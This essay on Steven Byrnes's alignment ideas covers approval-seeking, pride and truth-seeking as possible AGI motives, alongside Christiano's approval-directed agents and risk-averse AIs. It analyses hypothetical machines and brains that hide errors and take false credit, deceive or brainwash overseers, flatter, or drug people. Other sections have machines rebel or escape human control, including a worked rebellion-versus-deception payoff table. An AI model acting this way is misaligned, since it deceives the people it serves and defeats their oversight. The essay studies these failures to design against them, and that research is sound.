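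The brain that wants approval over many years thinks further ahead. It wants to correct the procedure because the same mistake could harm another patient in a way that people would notice. The sympathetic brain made the correction quietly, but this one has no reason to. It hides the error and presents the correction to the manager as a safety improvement it thought of on its own, and she thanks it in front of the staff.

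## A brain that takes pride in what people it admires would approve

In the last pharmacy case, the brain hid its mistake and enjoyed the staff's applause. Many people would have felt uncomfortable receiving applause they knew they didn't deserve. Byrnes traces this discomfort to Approval Reward, the innate drive behind our wish for friends to like and admire us. The brain in the pharmacy needed real people to be pleased with it, but Approval Reward also responds when we only imagine people's reactions. It can therefore make a plan feel good or bad before we act on it, even if nobody will ever hear of it.

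### What imagined approval adds

The drive is strongest face to face, but Byrnes explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that it spreads to similar situations, even when the other person is absent. Imagining a friend's admiration is much less pleasant than receiving it, but it takes almost no effort, and Byrnes suspects that most people do it thousands of times a day without noticing. When someone important to him praised one of his posts, he wanted to reread it immediately. He eventually concluded that he was imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

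Suppose the pastry chef's grandmother has died. One morning the chef realises she made a batch of croissants with slightly stale butter. Her customers wouldn't notice, but she pictures her grandmother's face and throws the batch away.

The kitchen robot with the secret button had no such reason to wash the knife when it was alone. No reward arrived, so the value it gave to doing so fell from 0.5 towards 0. Suppose instead that imagining its overseer's approval gives the robot a reward of 0.3. The first error is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the value falls to 0.48, and it eventually settles at 0.3. If the effort of washing counts as a loss of 0.1, the value still exceeds the loss and the robot goes on washing the knife. The robot can receive this reward while alone because Approval Reward, unlike a behaviourist reward, responds to what the robot is thinking.

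Byrnes thinks that pride is this imagined approval and that it shapes how people see themselves. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and slightly pity readers, he will probably think of walking as something he truly wants and of reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, he would probably see them the other way round. In Byrnes's view, thinking about ourselves usually involves some sense of how we look to others, so a desire feels like our own when the people we admire would approve of it.

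What people take pride in depends on whom they admire. It may be honesty, ruthlessness, tidiness or skill at skateboarding. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Approval Reward also makes people grab credit, dodge blame and pretend not to have noticed a problem. A designer who copied the drive would have to be careful about whom the machine admired, and would probably get some of these unattractive effects too.

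### Two kinds of wireheading

Wireheading means getting reward by taking over the reward signal or its source instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning gives a generally intelligent agent an incentive to do this. They propose that the agent instead treat its reward as evidence for learning a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. They also propose constraining the agent's actions to remove its incentive to tamper with the reward.

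*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. A robot whose utility function counts clean knives illustrates the easy problem. It can wash ten knives, or it can rewrite the function to return a million whatever happens. If the robot tries to maximize the number the function will return, it rewrites the function. If it instead judges both plans by its present function, washing scores 10 and rewriting scores 0, because rewriting cleans no knives. The pastry chef turned down the chalk pill in much the same way.

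The hard problem arises when a person does the judging, because a robot that tries to maximize its owner's evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash her. A similar change might help here if the robot judged each plan by what she would think of it now, before any brainwashing. She would presumably hate a plan to brainwash her, so the robot would drop it.

Demski describes three kinds of agent. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, lays the argument out as four cases:

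| | The agent tries to get a high score | The agent judges plans by the present standard |
|---|---|---|
| **A utility function gives the score** | It edits the function | It rejects the edit, which its present function scores badly |
| **A person gives the score** | It deceives or brainwashes the person | It rejects the manipulation, which the person as she is now would hate |

Demski points out that a designer who instead tried to punish every attempt at tampering would have to know all the tricks in advance, while the agent would keep getting smarter and finding new ones. Judging plans by the present standard makes most of these punishments unnecessary, though it creates other problems.

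Some critics think the whole discussion starts from a mistake because, as Turner argued, an agent needn't care about its reward signal at all. Demski grants that a reinforcement learner isn't, by definition, an agent that pursues reward. But he worries that if an agent did come to care about the signal, training wouldn't penalize it, because an agent that accurately models where its reward comes from will predict that reward at least as well as any other agent.

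### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* works out the bottom right-hand case of the table in some detail. A machine called Arthur estimates how highly a man called Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, or even be there. Arthur predicts Hugh's opinion but does nothing to improve it.

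The way Hugh rates actions affects which risks Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under him, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh should make a fatal mistake count for much more than a delay. He could give 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and, say, 0.995 to waiting. Arthur would then wait, because driving still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

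Christiano expects such an agent to fail gracefully. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do mediocre work, but he wouldn't secretly pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Arthur also wouldn't necessarily resist correction, because Hugh can approve of changing how Arthur makes decisions. Christiano's *Act based agents* adds that a machine needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of it killing them. A rough idea of what we want would therefore be enough for it to ask before doing anything drastic, and that idea could then improve.

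The drawback is that Arthur acts only when a plan looks good to both him and Hugh, so he can't use a brilliant chess move that Hugh would rate as a blunder. Christiano would strengthen Hugh by letting him think for longer, use computers or consult assistants, which could include other machines like Arthur. But he is wary of giving an imagined Hugh too long to think, because Hugh might reach strange conclusions, such as that he is living in a simulation, so a few hours at his desk seems safer. Christiano also worries that Arthur might need goal-directed reasoning to predict Hugh well, which could bring back the dangers this design is meant to avoid.

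Byrnes thinks the training methods Christiano proposed for building these agents would never produce anything very powerful. But he thinks the idea itself might have merit, because he sees a version of it in human pride.

### Why Alex won't trick Hugh

In Byrnes's example, Alex takes pride in his honesty because at least one person he greatly admires thinks honesty is good. Byrnes also calls this person Hugh. Alex would love Hugh's praise, but he wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest, even if he were sure the trick would work.

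Byrnes explains this by distinguishing the real Hugh from the one Alex imagines. If Alex carries out the trick, the real Hugh will be impressed next week. But the imagined Hugh can see the whole plan, and he is appalled. Alex feels some of that disapproval while deciding what to do, so the plan starts to seem bad to him. Like an approval-directed agent, he judges the plan by whether Hugh, as he is now, would approve of it.

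Byrnes accepts that other motives can outweigh pride, so the disapproval is only one consideration among several. To use made-up numbers, suppose Hugh's praise is worth 9 to Alex and the imagined disgust is worth −12. The total is −3, so he drops the plan. If Hugh's good opinion would also get him a job worth 5, the total is 9 + 5 − 12 = 2 and he goes ahead.

Alex's pride depends on what he believes Hugh values, even if Hugh is privately a liar. Hugh may also be dead or fictional. Byrnes thinks people can take pride in acting as Jesus or a cartoon character would want them to. This helps his argument, since nobody can gain anything by brainwashing a cartoon character. Alex might write a story in which the character praises him, but that is harmless.

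### What an imagined judge can get wrong

Demski asks how far we can trust a learned model of a person's judgement. A real overseer couldn't replace the model because there would be too many plans to review. According to Byrnes, a person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and useful work by a machine might involve billions or trillions. So the machine has to rely on a model of the overseer that it has learned from experience, and the model may differ from her in ways that matter.

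Demski shows how this can happen with a machine that learns what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled. "Building a bridge" fits the labels well, but "whatever these people labelled as building a bridge" fits at least as well, because it also matches their mistakes. No further example can rule out the second interpretation, because it matches whatever label people give. Similarly, a machine that learns about Hugh from his reactions can learn either what he values or what makes him smile, because his smiles are evidence for both.

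Demski tentatively suggests asking people about made-up cases, such as bridges in worlds where no human is around to judge them. To teach the machine about honesty, Hugh could tell it what he thinks of a character in a novel who lies and is never found out. Parents do something similar when they condemn the liar in a bedtime story. This would give the machine evidence that Hugh dislikes even lies he will never discover, though it might still learn only that he likes people who share his opinions of fictional characters.

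Demski also doubts that an approval-directed agent could compete with one that plans far ahead. Byrnes frames the problem as a limit on what the imagined overseer can understand. Suppose a machine that invents new materials considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The overseer doesn't know what this means, so it can't rate the plan. One reader suggested rewarding the machine for explaining such ideas until the overseer could follow them. This would also help to expose nonsense, but the machine could only use ideas it could explain.

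Pride may need less understanding than that. Byrnes imagines a string theorist who wants to behave in ways Jesus would approve of. Jesus can't check the equations, but the physicist can still picture how Jesus would feel about a faked result. Imagined approval can therefore guide how a person works even when it can't tell them which theory is right. This helps less when the harm lies in the technical details. A chemist who has never wondered whether her compound will poison a river won't imagine anyone disapproving of it.

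### Does pride explain why people accept change?

Many AI safety researchers, including Byrnes, expect powerful machines to defend their goals and resist correction. This sounds bizarre to most people, because people change their minds, defer to others and are often glad they did. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that both expectations are reasonable and that Approval Reward explains the difference.

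An agent that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting it until the job is done, because the desire helps bring about the cure. For an agent without Approval Reward, this kind of usefulness is nearly the only thing that can make a desire seem good. People have Approval Reward, so they can also feel proud or ashamed of a desire itself. If our friends admire people who grow and keep an open mind, we will be pleased to find that our goals have changed since we were twenty.

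Deference has a similar explanation. Christiano observed that if normal people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it, they would try something else. Byrnes agrees, and thinks this is because we care how the creatures see us. He explains long-term plans this way too. He thinks someone saving for a car usually enjoys saving, rather than suffering through it for a reward in three months, because she is proud of it and tells her friends how it is going. He also thinks the drive makes institutions possible. He estimates that about 99% of people are motivated to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, so honest police officers and judges can keep the few crooks under control.

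Byrnes explains an impressive amount with one drive, but he supports his case mostly with everyday examples that he chose himself, and several have simpler explanations. An eighteen-year-old may accept that her values will change because she can't do much about it, or because she rarely thinks about being sixty. Children depend on other people for so long that deferring to them may become a habit. People also resist change more than the argument suggests, for example when relatives argue with them about religion. Byrnes partly allows for this, noting that the desire to impress a real person in the future gives people a reason to preserve their goals, and that pride can reinforce itself by affecting whom we admire.

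Byrnes thinks sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward, so on his account they should guard their goals more carefully than other people do. But he also describes them as impulsive and as sometimes lacking a firm sense of who they are, which doesn't seem to fit that prediction. He attributes the impulsiveness to their low arousal. He may be right, but then sociopaths differ from other people in two ways, so they can't show what the absence of Approval Reward does by itself.

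Language models are deferential too, although nobody gave them this drive. Byrnes puts this down to their imitation of people who have it.

Psychologists also disagree about where norms come from. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes the view that people have a norm system, a set of mental mechanisms for picking up local rules, obeying them and punishing people who break them. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the version in which people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for rules. She argues that the evidence better supports a theory based on cultural evolution, which starts from three things people do: comply with norms, enforce them and comment on one another's behaviour. Byrnes's account shares something with both, since the drive is innate but not specific to rules, and the norms are learned.

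Punishment is the hardest part for Byrnes to explain. One of his readers pointed out that punishing a liar earns approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Otherwise nobody would have a reason to start. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons, like the sisters who wanted different dinners. Everyone learns from this, he says, that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can then show their loyalty to honesty by getting angry at liars. If he is wrong and people have a separate system for norms, a designer who copied only Approval Reward would leave out something important.

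### When nobody could ever find out

The most worrying objection is that pride depends on a small chance of exposure. Byrnes admits in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. Suppose he would lose 100 points if exposed and gain 2 by lying. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected loss is 5 points, more than he would gain, so he tells the truth. Once the chance falls below 2%, the lie is worth telling. A superintelligent machine could probably find lies with a far smaller chance of exposure.

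The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue therefore thinks Approval Reward can keep the peace only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. Some of Byrnes's colleagues go further and explain most human behaviour as a search for status, hidden by self-deception. A machine built on that principle would be the brain from the previous section, which seeks approval by any means.

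The optimist replies that Byrnes has misread his own motives. Byrnes feels uneasy about telling a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind finding out. But when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public, even though he knows it will annoy them. So he seems to care more about being honest and correct than about avoiding disapproval. If the thought of being a liar subtracts 3 from how good he feels, whatever the chance of exposure, then a lie that adds only 2 is never worth telling.

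Feelings can also persist despite what we know. Byrnes compares a secret misdeed to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider in it. A person can be certain the spider won't get out and still feel anxious. But the comparison also supports the pessimist, because someone who sat on the box every day for a year would probably calm down. A machine that told a thousand lies without consequences might similarly stop feeling ashamed.

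The pessimist expects this to happen to any mind that loses touch with people who can hold it to account. He points out that people start behaving strangely or badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The powerful also tend to surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes thinks this happens partly because flattery feels good and partly because subordinates are very eager to please someone so important. As a result, the people best placed to correct a ruler are the least likely to try. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years. That description is debatable, and one ruler can't settle the question. Lee also had to deal with voters, colleagues and foreign governments, which a superintelligent machine might not.

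Byrnes is sure that some people act on their view of themselves even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they love most will despise them for it. He relies on everyday observation, but an experiment can measure private honesty. Suppose 600 people each roll a die in private, and everyone who reports a six gets some money. About 100 should roll a six. If 220 report one, the experimenter can infer that about 120 of the other 500, or 24%, lied, without knowing which ones.

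A result like that would show that most people in the group stayed honest in private, but not why. Some might suspect a hidden camera, and others might never have thought of lying. A lost wallet full of cash is a more natural test, but whoever finds it may return it out of sympathy for the owner. The die roll isolates pride better because it has no obvious victim. Neither situation gives people much power over whoever might punish them, so even perfect honesty in both wouldn't refute the pessimist's main argument. Testing that argument would require comparing the same people before and after they gained real control over others, ideally for years.

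If real contact turns out to be necessary, the optimist hopes to find the mechanism behind it and adjust it in a machine. Byrnes takes a position between the two. He thinks motives like pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of setup, and that this depends on how a mind comes to value a virtue.

### Balancing pride with sympathy

Byrnes would give a machine both Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward, because pride could stop it from forcing happiness on people, which sympathy alone leads it to do. In the earlier example of Mara, the frustrated violin student, leaving her alone was worth 200 to the sympathetic machine over 100 days, finding her a better teacher 300, and keeping her on a drug drip 985. Now suppose the machine is also proud of respecting people's wishes, so the idea of drugging her against her will lowers its reward by 200. It multiplies all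 its sympathy by a weight w, and the effort of finding a teacher lowers its reward by 5.

If w is below 0.05, the machine does nothing, because the extra 100 the teacher brings isn't worth the effort. If w is above about 0.29, the drip's advantage over the teacher, 685w, exceeds the 200 the machine loses in shame, and Mara ends up on the drip. Between those values, the machine finds her a teacher. This is the kind of middle range Byrnes hopes for, though nobody knows where it would lie in a real machine.

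The range might also disappear as the machine gains power. Suppose it can drug six people at once and feels no more shame than it would for drugging one. The advantage of the drip is then 6 × 685w, which exceeds 200 once w is above about 0.049. Any weight large enough to make the machine find violin teachers is also large enough to make it drug all six people. To prevent this, its shame would have to grow with the number of people it harms, and human shame doesn't seem to do that reliably.

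The pessimist worries that a machine that wants everyone to be blissful, but is too proud to break society's norms, could shift those norms a little each year until people no longer objected to the drip. The optimist answers that pride doesn't have to be short-sighted, and that a machine that cares how it influences the world would notice it was steering people and disapprove of itself. He adds that people already have both drives, and normal people wouldn't force anyone into a machine that gave them endless pleasant experiences. The pessimist suspects that humanity is slowly moving in that direction anyway. Byrnes no longer thinks the problem is impossible to solve in principle, but he considers it a real way for the design to fail.

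### Who corrects the imagined judge?

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked what happens if the approval we imagine differs from what is actually good. Someone who wants real people's approval will find out when they are unhappy, but an imagined judge can't object to how we have imagined him, so there may be no feedback to correct a mistake. Wei Dai also couldn't think of anyone who worked on philosophy or long-term strategy mainly for the approval of a historical or fictional figure. Byrnes answered that he was studying how such a motive is possible at all, not proposing to build it into a machine as it stands, and that it doesn't matter to him how common it is. That fairly describes his project, but it doesn't answer what happens when imagined approval differs from what is good.

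One reader of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, who had been "pathologically selfless", described deliberately replacing the vague figure whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character of their choosing. Afterwards they felt proud of selfish acts, which had almost never happened before, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is a single anonymous account, so we can't infer from it how often such a change is possible. But it would presumably be much easier for a machine that could inspect and edit its own mind.

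A machine that judges everything by its present standard may not want to check that standard. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Its present standard gives half the weight to "deliver to the home" and half to "deliver to the office", so either delivery scores 0.5. Suppose the drone could find out where the customer is, but doing so would lower its score by 0.1. Its present standard would still give a delivery to the right place only 0.5, leaving a total of 0.4, so the drone doesn't ask.

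If the drone judged the plan by the standard it will have afterwards, it would ask, but it might also have a reason to influence that standard. It would be better to give it the goal of delivering to wherever the customer is, because the answer is then useful by its present standard too. Similarly, Alex would need an imagined Hugh who wants to be an accurate copy of the real Hugh, and who disapproves when Alex goes too long without talking to the real Hugh. Christiano makes the related suggestion that, in important cases, Hugh should have Arthur consult him in person even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants, so that Arthur will also ask when he only thinks he knows.

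Byrnes describes a dilemma over whether a machine should keep learning from real people's reactions. If it does, it will eventually meet situations where those reactions are misleading, and it may learn to produce the reactions without deserving them. If it stops, its idea of honesty will stay fixed while the world and its own understanding change, until the old lessons no longer mean what they once did. Byrnes instinctively finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continued learning, because people already live that way.

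Byrnes points out that programmers could use video recognition to choose whose approval a machine cares about, whereas parents can only watch as their teenagers come to admire terrible people. This control would be hard to maintain if the machine spent most of its time with other machines. A reader suggested that thousands of copies might come to want one another's approval instead of ours. The copies could then take pride in living up to values that had drifted far from human ones.

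### The pharmacy case with pride

Suppose the brain in the hospital pharmacy has only Approval Reward, and the person it most admires is the retired chief pharmacist who trained it. She used to report her own mistakes in front of the whole staff. The brain has found last week's dosing error, which nobody else will discover.

When the brain considers altering the record, it pictures the old pharmacist's reaction, and the thought lowers its score by 6. Reporting the error will disappoint the manager, which lowers its score by 2, but the brain also imagines the old pharmacist nodding, which raises it by 3. Reporting scores 1 and hiding scores −6, so the brain reports the error. Unlike the brain that wanted only approval, it also can't enjoy presenting the corrected procedure as its own clever idea, because the old pharmacist would know where the idea came from.

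A different teacher could have made the brain just as proud of hiding the error. If the old pharmacist had cared most about the hospital's reputation and admired colleagues who kept embarrassing matters quiet, the brain would have altered the record and felt it had done its duty.

Even with the right teacher, the brain has ways to avoid her disapproval without reporting anything. It could think only about the next prescription, or decide that a dose that did no harm wasn't really an error. Byrnes thinks people avoid disapproval in both ways, and also by coming to see the other person as unimportant. Seeing the teacher as unimportant might become easier for the brain every year, as it comes to know more about medicine than she does.

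## A brain that wants to understand and to share what it finds

The brain in the last pharmacy case reported its mistake because the teacher it admired happened to value honesty. Byrnes would like a machine's honesty to depend less on who trained it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, he tentatively favours a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would have read-only access to every book and website, think perhaps a hundred times faster than a person, and tell people what it had worked out. Its main subject would be how the world could survive a superintelligent machine that nobody controls. It would be disagreeable in that it would keep arguing an important point when most people would agree to differ.

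Byrnes took the idea from his own temperament. He says he writes about AI safety because he badly wants to find out the truth and share it, not mainly to impress anyone. He admits he may like the design partly because it feels familiar.

### Two routes to pride

The design keeps Approval Reward, the drive behind pride, but changes how the machine comes to be proud of honesty. Byrnes explains this using the example of Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

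On the "person-first" route, Bob's best friends and favourite celebrities think wine is wonderful, so Approval Reward makes him proud of knowing about it. On the "desire-first" route, his pride develops from his own love of drinking wine.

Byrnes suggests two ways this could happen, and both may operate at once. Wine excites Bob, so a sommelier who talks about it excites him too, and this excitement turns into a kind of admiration. In Byrnes's theory, we want a friend's approval in proportion to how aroused we feel when we think of them. This arousal is the factor *a* in the earlier formula r = a × f × p. Bob therefore starts to care what sommeliers would think of him. They would admire a man who knows his vintages, so he is proud of knowing them.

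The other way is what Byrnes calls "cross-talk" between thoughts, where Bob's own love of wine affects his idea of how other people feel about it. Byrnes used to think this depended on a mistaken belief that other people share our tastes. A clever machine would soon correct that mistake and might then lose its pride. He now leans towards a mechanism that needs no false belief and so could survive in a more intelligent mind, but he is unsure of the details and considers the question very important. His theory gives some reason to worry, since he argues elsewhere that ordinary learning would teach a mind to respond differently to "my pain" and "your pain". The same learning might also teach it to respond differently to "my insight" and "your insight".

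### From disliking confusion to honesty

A machine could be built to dislike being confused and to enjoy resolving its confusion. This wouldn't make it safe, because almost any machine with a goal will try to avoid confusion in order to reach it. Byrnes is interested in what happens when the machine also has social drives.

Suppose the machine reads an engineer's explanation of why a bridge fell down, and it solves a puzzle that had been bothering the machine. The machine enjoys this and comes to admire her. It imagines how she would react to its own explanations. She would like a clear one and despise a misleading one, so the machine feels proud when it is clear and ashamed when it misleads people. A lie leaves the listener more confused than before, and the machine and the people it admires dislike confusion.

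In an earlier example, a brain got 8 points of approval for flattering the pastry chef about her second shop and 3 for warning her. If imagining the engineer's contempt subtracts 7 points from flattery, flattery scores only 1, and the brain warns the chef.

Byrnes thinks compassion can also spread by the desire-first route. Everyone learns that compassionate people are good to have around, so people admire them and become proud of being compassionate themselves.

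On the person-first route, programmers would make the machine want the approval of an honest man like Hugh. This seems simpler, but they couldn't easily control which of Hugh's reactions it learned from. Suppose Hugh hears 100 answers. He praises the 80 that sound honest, though 10 of them are dishonest, and dislikes the other 20, which are honest but sound evasive. The rule "Hugh praises honest answers" is wrong about 30 of the answers, while "Hugh praises answers that sound honest" is right about all 100. So Byrnes expects the machine to learn to sound honest first.

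The desire-first route has weaknesses that he says less about. A machine that dislikes confusion could relieve it by accepting a neat conspiracy theory or avoiding a difficult subject, so it would also need to dislike being wrong, or at least to keep testing its theories against the world. Wanting to understand also doesn't always make people open, since a good poker player loves working out what the other players hold while misleading them about his own cards.

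Byrnes relies mainly on his own case. He says his scruples about honesty grew out of his dislike of confusion, and he thinks a disproportionate number of people doing good work in AI safety are similar. One reader of his post suggested, less flatteringly, that such people may be comfortable with public disagreement because they are sure they are right and expect everyone else to agree eventually. In that case, their honesty still depends on the approval they expect.

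Psychologists could test part of this by measuring how much people dislike confusion and then seeing who lies about a private die roll. In a closer test, people would discover a mistake in a colleague's favourite result when pointing it out would hurt them and nobody would notice if they kept quiet. If people who hate confusion spoke up more often, that would support Byrnes, although upbringing might explain both traits.

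### Three ingredients

To build a machine like this, engineers would need a reward for clearing up confusion, which might resemble existing formulas for curiosity. They would also need the same working social drives as a maternal instinct would, and Byrnes lists three ingredients for those:

| Ingredient | Options | Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts of human feelings that the reward function can read | Give the machine human-like feelings and copy the brain's way of locating them; let it learn about feelings by watching people, then find and label the concepts inside it; write the concepts by hand | Leans towards finding and labelling them |
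| Attention to these feelings when the machine notices or thinks about people | Copy the brain's method, probably with some reward for paying attention to people | Sees no other plausible option |
| Drives that respond to the resulting thoughts | Use videos of people for Sympathy Reward and live conversation for Approval Reward | Sees no other plausible option |

A complete account of how human emotions and moods work would help with the first ingredient, but nobody has one. Designers who use labelling also have to decide whether to keep updating the labels as the machine learns. The desire-first route may rule out the option Byrnes prefers, because if admiration starts with the machine's own excitement at someone else's insight, the machine may need feelings of its own. Byrnes hasn't decided whether it needs them.

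The second ingredient depends on the person flag, which Byrnes has since renamed the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex. The new name emphasises that the shift of attention is fast and involuntary. A machine with this reflex would find it harder to ignore how a listener felt.

In the live conversations, a person would set the machine a problem and say "great!" when it solved it. This could easily teach the machine to flatter people. Byrnes would accept some of that risk, because the machine is supposed to share its insights with real people, and he hopes to balance this motive against others.

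He finds the arrangement rather absurd. Someone who understood algorithms but had never met a human would be very unlikely to try to make a machine honest by combining pride, labelled feelings and a dislike of confusion. The pessimist in his dialogue compares the arrangement to a Rube Goldberg contraption and doubts that it would survive new technology or a large change in the machine's power. The optimist is encouraged that humans have revealed a possible solution nobody would otherwise have thought of, and suspects that a simpler theory would reveal better ones. This is a good reason to do more research, but it doesn't make this arrangement any more stable.

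### Three constraints

Byrnes judges the design against an alarming scenario. One group has already built a powerful brain-like AGI that cares nothing for people. The group asks him what reward function to write. Such AGIs need so little computing power that governments can hardly monitor who is training them. Other groups will have their own within a year or two, possibly within months, and attempts to stop the technology have failed.

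Any plan then has to satisfy three constraints. Technically, engineers must be able to give the machine the intended motive, and the motive must last. Strategically, the machine must help to protect the world from other people's dangerous machines within months. Byrnes says he would be pleased if the first company safely used its AGI to cure cancer, but he would still ask about the second company's AGI. Ethically and socially, people must be willing to carry out the plan. Byrnes expects the builders to dismiss the risk of extinction, so he thinks they would laugh at any proposal to do something illegal.

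He compares four designs:

| Design | Can engineers build it? | Would it protect the world in time? | Would people accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking adviser | There is a vague path | Only if people believe it and act | Yes, fairly easily |
| Solver of one bounded problem | Probably no more easily | He knows of no suitable problem | Not if the solution is drastic |
| Machine that acts alone | With more difficulty | Yes, if it is competent and well motivated | Perhaps |
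| Corrigible assistant | It would tend to flatter | It depends on what its users ask for | He gives no separate verdict |

People often suggest having a machine solve one bounded problem, whole brain emulation, because that sounds safer than giving it broad concerns. Emulation means scanning a person's brain and running it as software. In this scenario, nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail, so the machine would have to invent the technology quickly. The only method Byrnes can imagine involves injecting tiny robots that record trillions of connections between brain cells. The emulated people would then need months or years of careful work before they could help.

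A machine could instead solve the mathematics needed for a safer superintelligence, but nobody has a list of problems whose solutions would be enough. Drawing up that list would take broad judgement about technology and strategy, which is what the truth-seeking adviser is meant to provide.

The machine that acts alone would consider the same dangers as the adviser, then deal with them itself. Byrnes expects that it would permanently escape human control and prevent anyone from building a rogue superintelligence, perhaps by drastic and illegal means. Ideally, it would then leave people free or hand power to some better process. Engineers would have to get its values almost exactly right, because it could build whatever future it wanted. Its builders might agree to the plan only because they didn't expect it to take over.

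A corrigible machine, in the sense Byrnes takes from Paul Christiano, is an assistant that helps people with whatever they are already doing. One objection is that most people aren't trying to protect the world from superintelligence. Byrnes's optimist answers that some are, and that more would join them once brain-like machines existed. Byrnes also thinks the assistant would learn the ordinary idea of helpfulness, which rarely includes refusing to drop an argument. If engineers made it willing to argue, they would end up with the truth-seeking design again. He concludes that corrigibility is "strictly worse and harder".

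That ranking depends heavily on the scenario. If ten years passed between the first brain-like machine and the first uncontrolled one, a modest assistant would have time to be useful, and its owners would have time to correct it. An adviser that thinks for itself about the fate of the world would then seem riskier and less beneficial.

### Why Byrnes expects it to fail

Byrnes calls this his favourite plan, but he also writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail". Shapira puts Byrnes's overall estimate of the probability of doom at 90%.

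His main worry is that the machine will be right and people will ignore it. He believes protecting the world will take some drastic, unpopular step that everyone will be tempted to put off. The machine could earn trust with good forecasts or mathematical proofs, but a proof doesn't show that the machine has good political judgement. It could also be extremely persuasive, but then people would believe it even when it was wrong.

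Such a brain might well be wrong or have no answer. Byrnes points out that people with his temperament disagree all the time. He hopes engineers could give a machine a stronger desire for truth than any person has, and more ability to find it.

A brain that cares too little about the future will spend its time on interesting questions that don't help anyone, while one that cares too much will stop advising people and escape to solve the problem itself, which turns this design into the machine that acts alone. Byrnes thinks a middle setting exists because some people seem to have one. He cares how the future goes but says he would be terrified to be its benevolent dictator. His example is a little too reassuring, because he has never had the chance to become one.

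The machine may also need to do dangerous research, for example into nanotechnology, to understand what a rogue machine could do. Byrnes would have it explain this to people and let them decide. He expects people to have solved most of the technical problem of designing its motives before they build it. He has often criticised plans to hand that problem to AI, and would ask this machine to help only with narrower parts of it.

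### Would a cautious machine be simpler?

A reader argued that none of this is necessary if the machine dislikes risk. He drew on *Risk-Averse AIs*, a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley for the research group Forethought. The idea is to give a machine a bounded utility function, such as

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/100)

where x is the money it gets, in dollars. With this formula, $500 is worth 0.993 and the whole universe is worth barely more than 1. If a failed rebellion leaves the machine with nothing, it will prefer a guaranteed $500 to any rebellion with less than a 99.3% chance of success. It could want paperclips or anything else money can buy, and people could still afford its cooperation.

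Byrnes had not read the whole report, but he replied with a case in which people can't check the machine's advice. The machine has to propose a plan to stop a rogue superintelligence, and nobody will know if the plan works until it is too late. It can rebel, with a 50% chance of success. It can offer a plan that sounds good but won't work, collect $500 and later be destroyed along with everyone else. Or it can offer a plan that would work but that people may reject.

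To use made-up numbers, suppose ruling the universe is worth 1, $500 and lasting safety are worth 0.99, and destruction without payment is worth 0. People have a 40% chance of accepting the honest plan. The value of $500 followed by destruction depends on how the designer sets the machine's aversion to risk:

| Choice | Value if $500 followed by destruction is worth 0.6 | Value if it is worth 0.3 |
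|---|---|---|
| Rebel | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offer the plan that sounds good | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Offer the honest plan | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The machine flatters people in one case and rebels in the other. Changing its attitude to risk can't make honesty the best choice, because the honest plan is less likely to succeed than rebellion and its prize is slightly smaller. Honesty can be the best choice only if people are more than 50% likely to accept the honest plan.

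The reader conceded that this was a flaw. He proposed that people stop judging the plans and let the machine carry them out, which could raise the chance of success to nearly 100%. Byrnes answered that the machine wouldn't need to rebel if people had already let it out. It might well stop other rogue machines to protect itself, but people would then depend on a free machine that didn't care about them. The reader then proposed giving the machine control of its own payment account, so that cooperation would always be at least as safe for it as rebellion. But both would be almost certain to work for the machine, so people's safety would depend on a tiny difference between them.

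A cautious machine may be useful for work that people can check, or while it is too weak to escape. But Byrnes distinguishes caution from kindness, since a ruthless machine that fears getting caught will wait for a better plan. The truth-seeking machine, if it worked as he hopes, would give honest advice even when flattery would benefit it more.

Byrnes published six more posts between the July post and the end of August 2026, and none of their titles indicates a change to the plan. He says he will next study why people differ in personality, and how much of the difference comes from the strength of their innate drives. He wants to know why some adults seek the truth and others say what people want to hear. One reader warned him that research linking personality to genes and the brain is thin and scattered, so he may have to start almost from scratch.

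### The pharmacy case with truth-seeking

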